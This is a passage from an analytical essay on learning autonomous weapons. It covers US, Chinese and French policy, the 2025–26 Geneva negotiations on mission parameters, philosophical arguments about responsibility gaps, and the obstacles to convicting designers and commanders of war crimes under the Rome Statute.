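On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive, which may change this rule. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the department's head, Pete Hegseth, to ask how it would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or "compresses" testing (Gallego, 2026). His concern has a mathematical basis, because halving the number of failure-free trials doubles the failure rate that the tests cannot exclude. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in late July.

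Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the United States intends these levels to vary with the weapon and the mission. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. At the Geneva session of March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

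That choice of words matters to the control argument because a commander can exercise careful judgement before launching a weapon that nobody will control afterwards, much as Devitt's archer does with an arrow. The United States holds that people are responsible for what the weapon does, but does not base this on a claim that they control it throughout.

### China and France

In an April 2018 working paper, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics. They are lethal, they need no human intervention during the whole of a task, nobody can terminate them, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve. Evolution here means that the device learns by itself from interacting with its environment, and expands its functions and capabilities in a way that exceeds human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise this definition for leaving out most real systems.

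Their criticism is fair if a weapon must have all five characteristics, because hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not switch off. In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and called others acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. The criterion of evolution also leaves open whose expectations count. A turret that learns to recognise a new kind of drone, as its engineers hoped, has expanded its capabilities within human expectations. If it learns to shoot at ambulances, it has exceeded them, but it may already have killed someone. The criterion can help states decide which weapons to field only if people can tell in advance how far a weapon's learning will go.

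France is more concerned with who sets the mission. In 2021 its defence ethics committee distinguished partially autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones, which could change their own rules of operation, including those for engaging targets, beyond the framework that commanders had given them. France rejects fully autonomous weapons but accepts partially autonomous ones, provided that they cannot set or change their own mission without human approval.

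This is easier to check than China's criterion, because designers can store the mission in a file that the learned model has no permission to change. But the drone in the forest followed its mission as written and still attacked lorries, and learning can cause the same kind of failure without changing the file.

The rules treat a workshop update and in-use learning quite differently:

| Rule | Engineers retrain the model in a workshop | The weapon learns during an attack |
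|---|---|---|
| Legal review | new review if the change is important enough | lawyers must judge in advance what the weapon may become |
| US directive (2023) | new tests | new tests, which nobody can run in flight |
| China's criterion (2018) | outside the criterion | inside it if the weapon exceeds human expectations |
| France's position | acceptable, because people approve the change | unacceptable if the weapon alters its mission or rules |

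### The Geneva clause on learning

The negotiators in Geneva came close to the French approach. Under paragraph 7C of Box III in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "should" take measures to stop a weapon from "significantly" changing its own mission parameters unless there is "human intervention". The paragraph names real-time machine learning as one way in which such a change could happen. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, even within the draft.

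The clause covers changes that the system makes by itself, so it does not cover a workshop update. Its effect on learning during use depends mainly on the meaning of "mission parameters", which the draft does not define. The preceding paragraph mentions types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements, which are a reasonable starting point for a definition.

Suppose a commander sets the target type to "rocket launcher", and the drone then updates its recognition model until it also flags tractors. On a narrow reading, the drone has not changed the target type, because the setting is still "rocket launcher", but on a broad reading it has, because tractors and their drivers can now be targeted.

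The reference to machine learning favours the broad reading. Real-time learning normally changes a model's parameters and leaves the mission settings alone, so on the narrow reading the reference would cover very few cases. One might be a learned planning system that rewrites the boundary after calculating that the mission would go better in a larger area, which the clause would cover on either reading.

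Türkiye seems to favour something narrower. In its statement of 4 September, it said that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, and mentioned self-protection and navigation. Nobody is likely to object to a drone that learns to fly in a crosswind, but target recognition is also an autonomous function within authorised parameters, and Türkiye's wording does not exclude it.

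"Human intervention" is also vague. The clause would restrain designers considerably if it means that a person must review and approve each change, but hardly at all if a commander can tick a box before launch that allows the weapon to update itself.

### From "significantly" to "material"

The most open disagreement was over how big a change has to be. According to Acheson, some participants at the January consultation were worried by the word "significantly", and a few pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously. But without that word, the rule would forbid a weapon that had lost contact with its operators from adjusting even trivial settings, and states would probably ignore a rule that strict.

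The trouble is that small changes add up. Suppose each update raises a drone's false-alarm rate by 1 per cent of its current value, which nobody would call significant. After 50 updates the rate has grown by a factor of

$$1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$$

so the drone makes 64 per cent more false alarms than at the start. The clause does not say whether to judge each step or the total. A designer who wanted to comply in good faith would have to compare the weapon with the version that people last approved, and stop it from learning once the difference reached a fixed limit.

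Delegates objected to similar words elsewhere in the text. On 2 September Mexico, speaking about legal reviews, supported Belgium's objection to the term "substantial". The next day the chair presented a new draft that used "material" throughout. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he explained that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

He did not define "material" either, but the change of wording is arguably an improvement. In law, a fact is usually material if it could affect somebody's decision. A change in the weapon would then be material, whatever its size, if it would have mattered to the commander who launched the weapon or to the lawyers who approved it. Moving a boundary by 50 metres is a small change, but it is material if it brings a school inside the area. A slow rise in false alarms becomes material once the commander would no longer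 have launched the weapon.

### What survived in September 2026

The clause very probably survived in the report that the group adopted that night. Türkiye's statement shows that a provision on mission parameters was still in the text a few hours earlier, as paragraph 36D. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the main things removed in the final bargaining, and this provision is not among them. Neither source mentions machine learning, so the explicit reference to it may have been removed. Human Rights Watch's statement from three days earlier, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), had already summarised the provision without that reference or any threshold, as meaning that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

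The removal of other requirements matters more for the control argument. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report no longer requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Some delegations did not accept these as established legal terms, so the chair had apparently tried to save them the day before by adding an explanation of what they meant. The ICRC had called such requirements essential for meaningful human control. The remaining requirement is more modest. As the chair described it in a United Nations transcript of a later meeting, people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

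References to design and development disappeared too. The December draft had said that states must take its prohibitions and requirements into account in the design, development and use of these weapons. The chair also dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons, because some delegations rejected the binding word "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The text on human control now says much less about designers, who set most of the limits on a learning weapon before any commander sees it.

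The report was only a proposal to the Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. By September, 70 of the Convention's 128 parties supported negotiations on a binding instrument, but the conference decides by consensus. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November the conference instead gave the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only at the end of that period whether the instrument will be binding. Until then no treaty specifically limits what a weapon may learn in use, and each state has to apply the general law of armed conflict and any rules of its own.

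## Control as a condition of moral responsibility

Government requirements for tests, legal reviews and hard limits do not settle who deserves blame when a weapon still kills the wrong people, a question philosophers have debated since 2004. Both sides judge responsibility by control, which defenders of the control argument say is present and their critics say is lacking.

### Machines that learn on the job

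Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He held that people are responsible for an action only if they control it, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.

Matthias explained that the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user. The manual describes what the machine will do, so anyone who uses the machine as described accepts the consequences. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

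Learning makes it harder to assign responsibility on the basis of control. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on facts it had collected on Mars. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them, and called such cases a responsibility gap. He added that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve, so its designer must permit them.

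Designers who cannot predict a particular mistake can often predict how many there will be. Matthias dismissed this reply in a footnote, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. He is right about that, but one of his own examples shows why error rates still matter. The designers of a program that diagnosed lung cancer from cell samples made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. They could not know which healthy patients would be wrongly diagnosed, but they did decide which kind of mistake would be more common, and a patient could reasonably ask them to justify that decision.

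Matthias's argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning during use, but no fielded weapon is publicly known to do this. If a weapon's model is frozen before use, a test report can serve as a partial operating manual, though it becomes a poor one when the terrain changes, for example from farmland to forest.

### Surrendering soldiers and child soldiers

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that correctly identifies enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and deliberately bombs them, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

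Sparrow thought that the programmers of an autonomous weapon should be held responsible if it attacks the wrong targets because they were negligent. But if they warned the army that this might happen, in his view responsibility passed to whoever used the weapon anyway. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He thought blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

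Sparrow accepted that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and that an officer who orders the use of a merely unpredictable weapon is responsible in the same way. He denied that the officer is responsible when a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the order then influences the attack without determining it. He argued that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer, and whose suffering would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

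Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but they are too young to answer for what they do. His main concern was that life-and-death decisions fall to someone who cannot be responsible for them, rather than that children are unreliable. He noted that a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expected intelligent weapons to fall between tools and moral agents in the same way. Blaming the officer anyway is unfair to the officer, but blaming nobody wrongs the dead, because Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the people killed in it. He wrote that killing without such responsibility treats the enemy "like vermin".

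The comparison also counts against him. Most people would condemn a warlord who armed children and sent them into a village, and would not accept his lack of control over them as an excuse.

Sparrow's aircraft is also unlike any weapon now in service. It attacks despite recognising the surrender, whereas a drone that mistakes a timber lorry for a rocket launcher has misidentified its target. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The same is arguably true of a weapon with a frozen target-recognition model, and if so, his reasoning makes the commander responsible for its errors.

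Matthias and Sparrow's reasoning has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control over it.
2. A learning weapon can do harm that no designer, commander or operator controlled.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible for the harm itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for it.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a weapon could be responsible, so the replies focus on control and on whether the conclusion matters. Even a complete refutation of Matthias and Sparrow would not establish the control argument, because they treat control as necessary for responsibility, while the control argument requires it to be sufficient. Devitt's archer controls her shot but deserves no blame if someone steps into its path, which suggests that control is not sufficient.

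### Control over a strike and control over a risk

Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, agrees that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have it. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives the order and in none where the commander does not. An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time has this kind of control.

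Suppose the officer instead tells the weapon to patrol a region and attack lawful targets, and then loses contact with it. The officer no longer controls whether it bombs a particular vehicle, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led it to another vehicle or to none. Himmelreich replies that the officer still controls whether a broader outcome occurs, in which the weapon bombs some target or no target. Taken literally, this outcome is guaranteed once the weapon is launched, so controlling it is just controlling the launch, which Matthias and Sparrow never denied the officer does. Himmelreich's more useful point is that launching the weapon creates a risk of wrongful harm, and that the officer can be responsible for taking that risk.

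He supports this with the case of a killer who has two people at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him on that ground.

How far a commander resembles this killer depends on the weapon's error rate. The drone that hunted rocket launchers among 196 other vehicles was almost certain to make at least one wrong attack on farmland. For any false-alarm rate $q$, if the errors are independent, the probability is

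$$1 - (1-q)^{196}$$

| False-alarm rate $q$ | Chance that it attacks one given lorry | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (forest) | 10% | almost 100% |
| 2% (farmland) | 2% | 98% |
| 0.1% (a much better model) | 0.1% | 18% |

The commander who launches into the forest is very close to the killer with the machine. Any one lorry will probably survive, but somebody will almost certainly die who should not have, and only if the commander launches. The definition has an odd consequence, however: commanders have the most control over whether wrongful harm occurs when their weapons are worst. With the best model in the table, about four launches in five involve no wrong attack at all. A wrong attack then no longer follows from the order in all similar situations, and what the commander controls is the added risk:

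$$r = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{launch}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no launch})$$

A commander can reduce $r$ by choosing a smaller area or a shorter mission, and can make it zero by not launching. Designers can reduce $r$ with better training data and more tests.

Control over a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy for taking it. Himmelreich describes a mountain-rescue commander who sends rangers on a rescue that everyone knows is dangerous, to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. The climber and one ranger die. Himmelreich calls the commander answerable, meaning that others can demand an explanation, and perhaps an apology, even if the decision was good. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on factors such as the evidence available at the time and whether the decision was reckless or negligent.

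He thinks commanders will usually know enough to be responsible, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes. Foreseeing this is enough to make them answerable, but the prediction is too general to justify blaming them.

### Gaps that arise only when everyone was careful

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when responsibility gaps are supposed to arise. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to find out what might go wrong. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame despite the vehicle's autonomy, and would be even more so if she had known of a high risk or wanted the harm.

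A gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Ann-Katrien Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, calls these the hard cases. Königs asks what autonomy contributes to them, that is, which conduct would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to do damage but deserves none because the machine is autonomous. He finds no clear answer in the literature. After all, nobody is to blame when an ordinary, carefully aimed shell hits a convoy that nobody could have expected.

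One possible answer is to compare the weapon with a soldier instead of a shell. Suppose a relief convoy is flying large white flags, but the drone's model was never trained on vehicles with flags and classifies one of the lorries as a launcher. Any attentive soldier would notice the flags, and one who fired without looking properly would be at fault. The army has replaced that soldier with a drone, which cannot be at fault, and its designers and commander may have done everything that anyone could reasonably ask of them. Königs could reply that the designers were careless not to test the model on white flags, and in this example he would probably be right. Still, there will be other things a soldier would notice that no reasonable designer would think to test.

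Even if responsibility gaps exist, Königs doubts that they do much harm. Some writers worry that people will take less care if nobody can fairly blame them. He answers that gaps protect only those who took care, so the careless still have reason to fear blame. This is correct in principle, but investigators have to tell careful designers from careless ones, which is harder if nobody can explain why the model failed.

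Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that killing people when no one is responsible for their deaths shows intolerable disrespect. He thinks that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, the lives saved would matter far more than any disrespect the killings expressed, and a government could show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments. This is persuasive as long as the weapons do save lives. But Sparrow also held that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and the reasons for it, and a monument does not give them that information. An officer required to explain the launch could provide much of it, even if the officer deserves no blame.

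### Accepting responsibility in advance

Control may not be necessary for moral responsibility if someone accepts that responsibility voluntarily. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard published a more detailed version in 2022. According to Bartlomiej Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), the people who design, develop and deploy a weapon make a "moral gambit". They go ahead knowing it may do things nobody can predict, and accept moral responsibility for those things too. To make this fair, Taddeo and Blanchard want these people to understand the weapon as well as possible and weigh its risks against its benefits. They also call for ethical audits and a procedure for finding mistakes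 and making amends. They would permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, so by their own account it cannot close the responsibility gap for weapons meant to kill people.

An officer who accepts responsibility for a weapon may take on a duty to explain its mistakes and help repair the damage, just as someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend cannot, despite having done nothing wrong. Blame is harder to take on voluntarily. If the officer deserves blame, it is because using the weapon was a bad gamble, and the officer would deserve it even without having accepted responsibility.

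Chomanski raises a more practical objection: he doubts that militaries would enforce such an arrangement. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. People chose that target, so machine autonomy played no part in the outcome. An army that punishes nobody when it knows who made the decision is unlikely to be stricter with an officer who accepted responsibility for something unpredictable.

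Chomanski fears that officers would become too cautious if armies did enforce the arrangement. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, who are blamed for approving harmful drugs but seldom for deaths caused by delay. In the early 1980s, reviewers there were ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months. Their supervisor agreed that it was safe and effective but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Officers might similarly decline to use a weapon that would have saved lives. This is a real concern, though probably a smaller one for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict than for a drug supported by good evidence.

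### Joint responsibility

Proponents of the gap argument consider programmers and commanders separately and conclude that neither group is responsible. Seumas Miller (2025) argues that they can be responsible together. On his account, each participant in a joint action is responsible for their own contribution and shares responsibility for the result. His example is a drone crew in which an analyst establishes that a man is laying a bomb and an operator then fires. Neither would act without the other, and both aim to ensure that the man dies only if he is laying a bomb.

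This helps most when knowledge is divided between people. The designers of the launcher-hunting drone knew its error rate, and the commander knew how few launchers there were. They can share the blame for not having talked to each other.

Joint responsibility does not close the responsibility gap if everyone was careful and shared what they knew, because then nobody in the group did anything wrong. Miller's case against the gap does not depend on holding such people responsible. He argues that officials and commanders who know, or ought to know, that a weapon is unpredictable are responsible if they deploy it and it does unjust harm, and that informed designers and manufacturers share that responsibility. He also thinks armies can create new responsibilities by redesigning people's jobs, for example by deciding before a weapon is launched which commanders will be jointly answerable for its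 use.

Miller does not think unpredictability alone rules out weapons that learn. Such a weapon may be acceptable if it does not learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates far from civilians for an important purpose. Nearly all of these conditions reduce $r$. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation, but would sometimes allow weapons that attack by themselves while a human supervises. He admits that a supervisor may be physically able to stop an attack but have no time to judge whether to stop it. In that case, he holds the commanders who decided to use the weapon responsible for the result.

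### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Himmelreich defines control by what happens after an order. In their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define it without requiring that anyone give orders during the attack. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
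- Tracing: its effects trace back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible.

Himmelreich remarks that this account requires a great deal of the weapon, whereas his own requires a great deal of the commander. Miller would say that the demand on the weapon is too great if taken literally, because a machine cannot recognise a moral reason and can only respond to physical substitutes, such as a uniform of a certain colour or the absence of other people nearby.

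A substitute may be good enough in one place but not in another. The launcher-hunting drone tracks the commander's wish to spare civilian drivers fairly well on farmland but fails to do so among the timber lorries in the forest, although the commander's reason and the model are the same in both places.

A drone that reliably spared civilians would still fail the tracing condition if the engineers who understood the drone had left the company and the officers who used it had never learned its limits.

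### A dog, a unit and a turret

Suppose a police handler releases a dog to stop a burglar, and it bites a jogger. Like many learned models, the dog has learned from rewards, and nobody can inspect what it learned. But the handler knows how dogs behave, and a well-trained dog lets go on command, so the conditions of knowledge and control are both fairly well satisfied while the dog can hear the handler. Once it is out of earshot, the handler can no longer call it off, much as an operator cannot call off a drone that has lost its radio link.

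People will judge the handler mainly on the decision to release the dog. If the dog had always been reliable and the park looked empty, the handler owes the jogger help and an apology but deserves little blame. If the handler knew that the dog chased runners, they deserve much more blame for the same bite, even though they had no more control over it. Himmelreich notes that his definition of a responsibility gap also covers harm done by animals, which makes him wonder whether such gaps are a problem in themselves. Dogs are reassuring partly because people have long experience with them, which they don't have with a new model.

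In the second case, a commander has two units available and sends the one that killed civilians in the last two villages to search a third. The commander forbids violence, but the troops kill again. Tracking fails because the troops do not respond to the commander's reasons. Tracing succeeds because the commander knew what they might do. Meaningful human control requires both conditions, so the commander lacked it. The commander still deserves blame for sending a unit that nobody could control when a better one was available, so responsibility does not require control over the killings.

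So a person can be to blame for lacking control. Matthias and Sparrow can keep their principle only by allowing that control over the risk is enough, and then they lose much of their conclusion. The comparison with weapons is imperfect, though, because these soldiers are guilty themselves and probably bear most of the blame, whereas a weapon cannot bear any. It does not follow that the soldiers' share would pass to the commander if a weapon took their place.

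In the third case, a designer discovers that a gun turret which learns in use sometimes begins to track passenger aircraft. She cannot find out why, but she delivers it to the army without disclosing the problem in order to meet the contract deadline. Tracking is unreliable, and she understands the turret only well enough to know that it is dangerous. Although she will have no control over any later shot, she had complete control over the delivery, and if the turret shoots down an airliner she is as reckless as anyone in Königs's examples.

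Suppose instead that the designer tells the army everything and it buys the turret anyway. Sparrow would transfer responsibility to the army, while Miller would hold her partly responsible. Matthias's account of the operating manual supports Miller, because a manual transfers control by describing what a machine will do. The warning "It may track airliners, and we do not know why" gives an officer a good reason to refuse the turret but no way of using it safely. The designer has warned the army without giving it control, so she still has to justify offering the turret for sale.

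### The control that designers and commanders have

According to the control argument, whoever sets a weapon's bounds controls what happens inside them. This is largely true of risks but false of particular strikes. People do much to determine how likely a weapon is to kill the wrong person when they freeze its model, limit its area and time of operation, test it and decide whether to launch it, but these choices do not determine whom it kills.

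A person who controls a risk can be blamed for it only if the risk was unreasonable and they knew that or should have found out. The commander who sent the drone into the forest after a warning can be blamed by this standard. The commander whose well-tested drone encountered an unfamiliar relief convoy cannot, and owes the survivors an explanation but not an admission of guilt. Bellaby would punish both commanders alike, which ignores the difference between a reasonable risk and an unreasonable one.

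Whether a wrong attack is foreseeable also depends on how many launches a person is deciding about. With the best model in the table, an officer who launches one drone has an 18 per cent chance of causing a wrong attack and may reasonably hope for none. A minister who approves a thousand such launches should expect about 180 of them to involve a wrong attack. The minister cannot know where or when these will happen, but can hardly call them unforeseen and must be able to justify all 180.

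## Criminal responsibility of designers and commanders

A minister who approves a thousand launches may have to justify 180 wrong attacks, but that does not make the minister a war criminal. A court can convict someone only if prosecutors prove every element of a particular crime. For the war crime of attacking civilians, they must prove that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its object, that the attack was connected to an armed conflict, and that the accused had the required state of mind (mens rea). Designer control helps prove that a designer caused the harm, but it does little to prove the other elements.

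The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. National courts can also try war crimes, sometimes under different rules. For example, under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attack kills or seriously injures someone, whereas under the Rome Statute directing the attack is enough.

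### Who carries out the attack

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), the international lawyer Paola Gaeta argues that whoever uses a drone that destroys a bus has attacked the bus, even if nobody told the drone to destroy it and even if the drone failed.

She first rules out holding the drone itself criminally responsible. Some criminal lawyers count any physical movement as an act, so a robot acts whenever it moves its arm. But on the traditional view, an act must express somebody's will, and a weapon running an algorithm that other people wrote has no will.

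Gaeta also cites the Elements of Crimes, the official guide to the offences in the Rome Statute. For this crime, it separately requires that the perpetrator directed an attack and that the object of the attack was civilian. If "directed" already meant "aimed at civilians", the second requirement would be redundant. So a commander directs an attack by launching the drone, and the drone's choice of a bus affects only the second requirement. Lawyers treat a conventional missile that goes astray in the same way.

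This is convincing, and it prevents a commander from arguing that the machine carried out the attack. But it makes the attack the user's act rather than the designers', because an engineer who trains a recognition model does not launch the attack.

Prosecutors can also charge a designer under Article 25 of the Rome Statute. It covers people who commit a crime through somebody else, even an innocent person. If an engineer secretly trains a drone to attack ambulances and an unsuspecting officer launches it, the engineer has used both the officer and the drone to commit the crime. Article 25 also covers people who help with a crime, for instance by supplying the means, but only if they do so for the purpose of facilitating it. Neither rule applies to a designer who wanted the weapon to work properly.

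Prosecutors have tended to pursue users even when civilian machines kill. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and US accident investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver. Prosecutors charged the driver but dropped the criminal investigation of the company.

### Which risks belong to the programmer

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without somebody's conduct. Under this test, both a drone's designers and the people who built its battery cause every strike it makes, so courts need a narrower test. Marta Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) bases its test on control.

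Bo draws on several legal traditions to define when a programmer causes a harm. Under the American Model Penal Code, people cause a harm through recklessness or negligence if it falls within a risk they knew of or should have known of. Under some German theories, causation depends on whether someone created or increased a risk that the law was meant to prevent. Some international lawyers would limit causation to dangers that arise from a person's own activity and that the person has the power to avoid. Bo combines these ideas into a two-part test, under which a programmer legally causes a harm if the programmer could understand and foresee the risk and if preventing it was part of the programmer's job.

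She then sorts the ways in which a weapon can go wrong:

| Source of the failure | Example | Bo's view of the programmer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | a poorly designed method of recognising targets | may be responsible |
| Data | wrong labels, or images unlike those in combat | usually not responsible, because the error was hard to foresee or somebody else made it |
| User | an officer who sets or supervises the targets | shares control, and has more of it when updating the weapon for a particular operation |
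| Enemy interference | hacking, false data, disguised targets | responsible only if the interference was foreseeable and the programmer could have protected the weapon |
| Changing conditions | new enemy tactics that make old data misleading | not responsible if the change was hard to foresee |

She also places failures of communication, including those that jamming causes, outside the programmer's control.

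Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about unreliable data to owe a duty of care, though she expects that they will. This already looks too generous to them. By 2021 a US Air Force general had publicly described a target-recognition system that failed when its images came from a different sensor. A designer who trains a drone on one sensor today and never tests it with another would find it hard to argue that a resulting failure was unforeseeable.

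Bo defines a programmer as someone who writes instructions for computers, which leaves out the people who label images or run the tests. A labelling error may be outside the programmer's control but within the control of the designers as a group. But criminal courts convict individuals, and if a company divides the work into small enough tasks, some risks may not be part of anybody's job.

Proving causation also requires evidence about each victim. Suppose a drone's false-alarm rate in a forest is 10 per cent because its designers carelessly left timber lorries out of the training images, and that it would otherwise have been 2 per cent. If the better model would have made only mistakes that the worse one also made, the carelessness accounts for

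$$\frac{10 - 2}{10} = 80\%$$

of the wrong strikes. For any one dead driver, an 80 per cent probability falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators may be able to do better if the model is frozen. They can train a second model with the missing images and show it the drone's recording of that driver's lorry. If the second model consistently holds fire, the omission probably caused the death. For a drone that learned in use, they would also need the version of the model that made the strike, which the drone may not have saved.

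### Peacetime work and wartime deaths

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta thinks this generally excludes programmers because they usually work in peacetime and not for any particular war. Bo disagrees because programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict, and they still have control over the weapon when it is used.

Her point about upgrades is the stronger of the two. Engineers who retrain a model for units fighting a war, using last month's footage from it, are plainly working for that war. As armies update their weapons more often, fewer designers can say that they finished their work before the fighting began.

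The claim that a designer's control continues while the weapon is in use is harder to accept. The designer's work may have ended years before, even though its effects continue. The Elements of Crimes also require that the perpetrator was aware of the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. An engineer who left the company in 2023 could not have been aware, while working there, of a war that began in 2026.

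Gaeta suggests that peacetime designers could be held responsible if courts read the duty to review new weapons, in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, as also binding the individuals who develop them. A serious failure to review a weapon could then be a crime in itself. She presents this as an idea that lawyers still have to explore. Such a crime would fit designers better than a charge of attacking civilians, because it would punish their own failure at work rather than a strike that someone else ordered. But Article 36 imposes a duty on states, and making its breach a crime for individuals would probably need new law.

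### Intent, knowledge and accepted risk

The mental element is the greatest obstacle to convicting designers. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

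Lawyers distinguish several states of mind, which a commander who launches a drone near a bus might have:

- Direct intent: the commander wants the drone to destroy the bus.
- Oblique intent: the commander does not want this, but knows that it is practically certain to happen.
- *Dolus eventualis*: the commander sees that it may happen and accepts that it may. The closest concept in English-speaking countries is recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.
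- Negligence: the commander does not see the risk, but should have.

Article 30 clearly covers direct and oblique intent. Its wording leaves more room for argument about *dolus eventualis*, and the ICC's judges at first disagreed about whether it was covered. In January 2007, the chamber that confirmed charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers, held that Article 30 included *dolus eventualis*. Badar (2009) notes in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* that the same chamber avoided relying on the concept in another case the following year.

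A different chamber rejected it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) points out that the drafters wrote "will occur" rather than "may occur". The judges took this to require "virtual certainty", meaning the consequence will follow unless something unexpected prevents it.

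The trial judges in *Lubanga* adopted that approach. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012) excludes *dolus eventualis* and adds that awareness of a low risk is not enough. The majority still described the test in terms of risk, because nobody can know the future, and this left some doubt about how high the risk had to be. The court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (December 2014) set the threshold at virtual certainty.

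Article 30 is only a default rule. For the recruitment of child soldiers, for example, the Elements of Crimes require only that the accused should have known that a recruit was under 15. They do not lower the threshold for attacks on civilians, and Gaeta reads them as requiring intent about both the attack and its civilian object. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which worked under different rules, seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. A national court that follows the tribunal's approach might therefore convict a commander whom the ICC would have to acquit.

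Negligence falls below all these standards. Additional Protocol I covers only attacks made "wilfully", and Bo accepts that a programmer's negligence cannot amount to a war crime. Excluding negligence makes sense because soldiers make decisions quickly and with poor information, so honest mistakes are common in war. An officer who misreads a map and shells a village may deserve to lose their command, but calling them a war criminal would blur the difference between that officer and one who shelled it deliberately.

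ICC judges have read Article 30 to exclude recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, which is a problem for Bo's theory. Showing that a programmer could foresee a risk may settle causation, but it is not enough to establish guilt under that article. Bo herself says that if these mental states do not count, programmers will escape responsibility in most of the cases likely to arise.

### The case for a lower threshold

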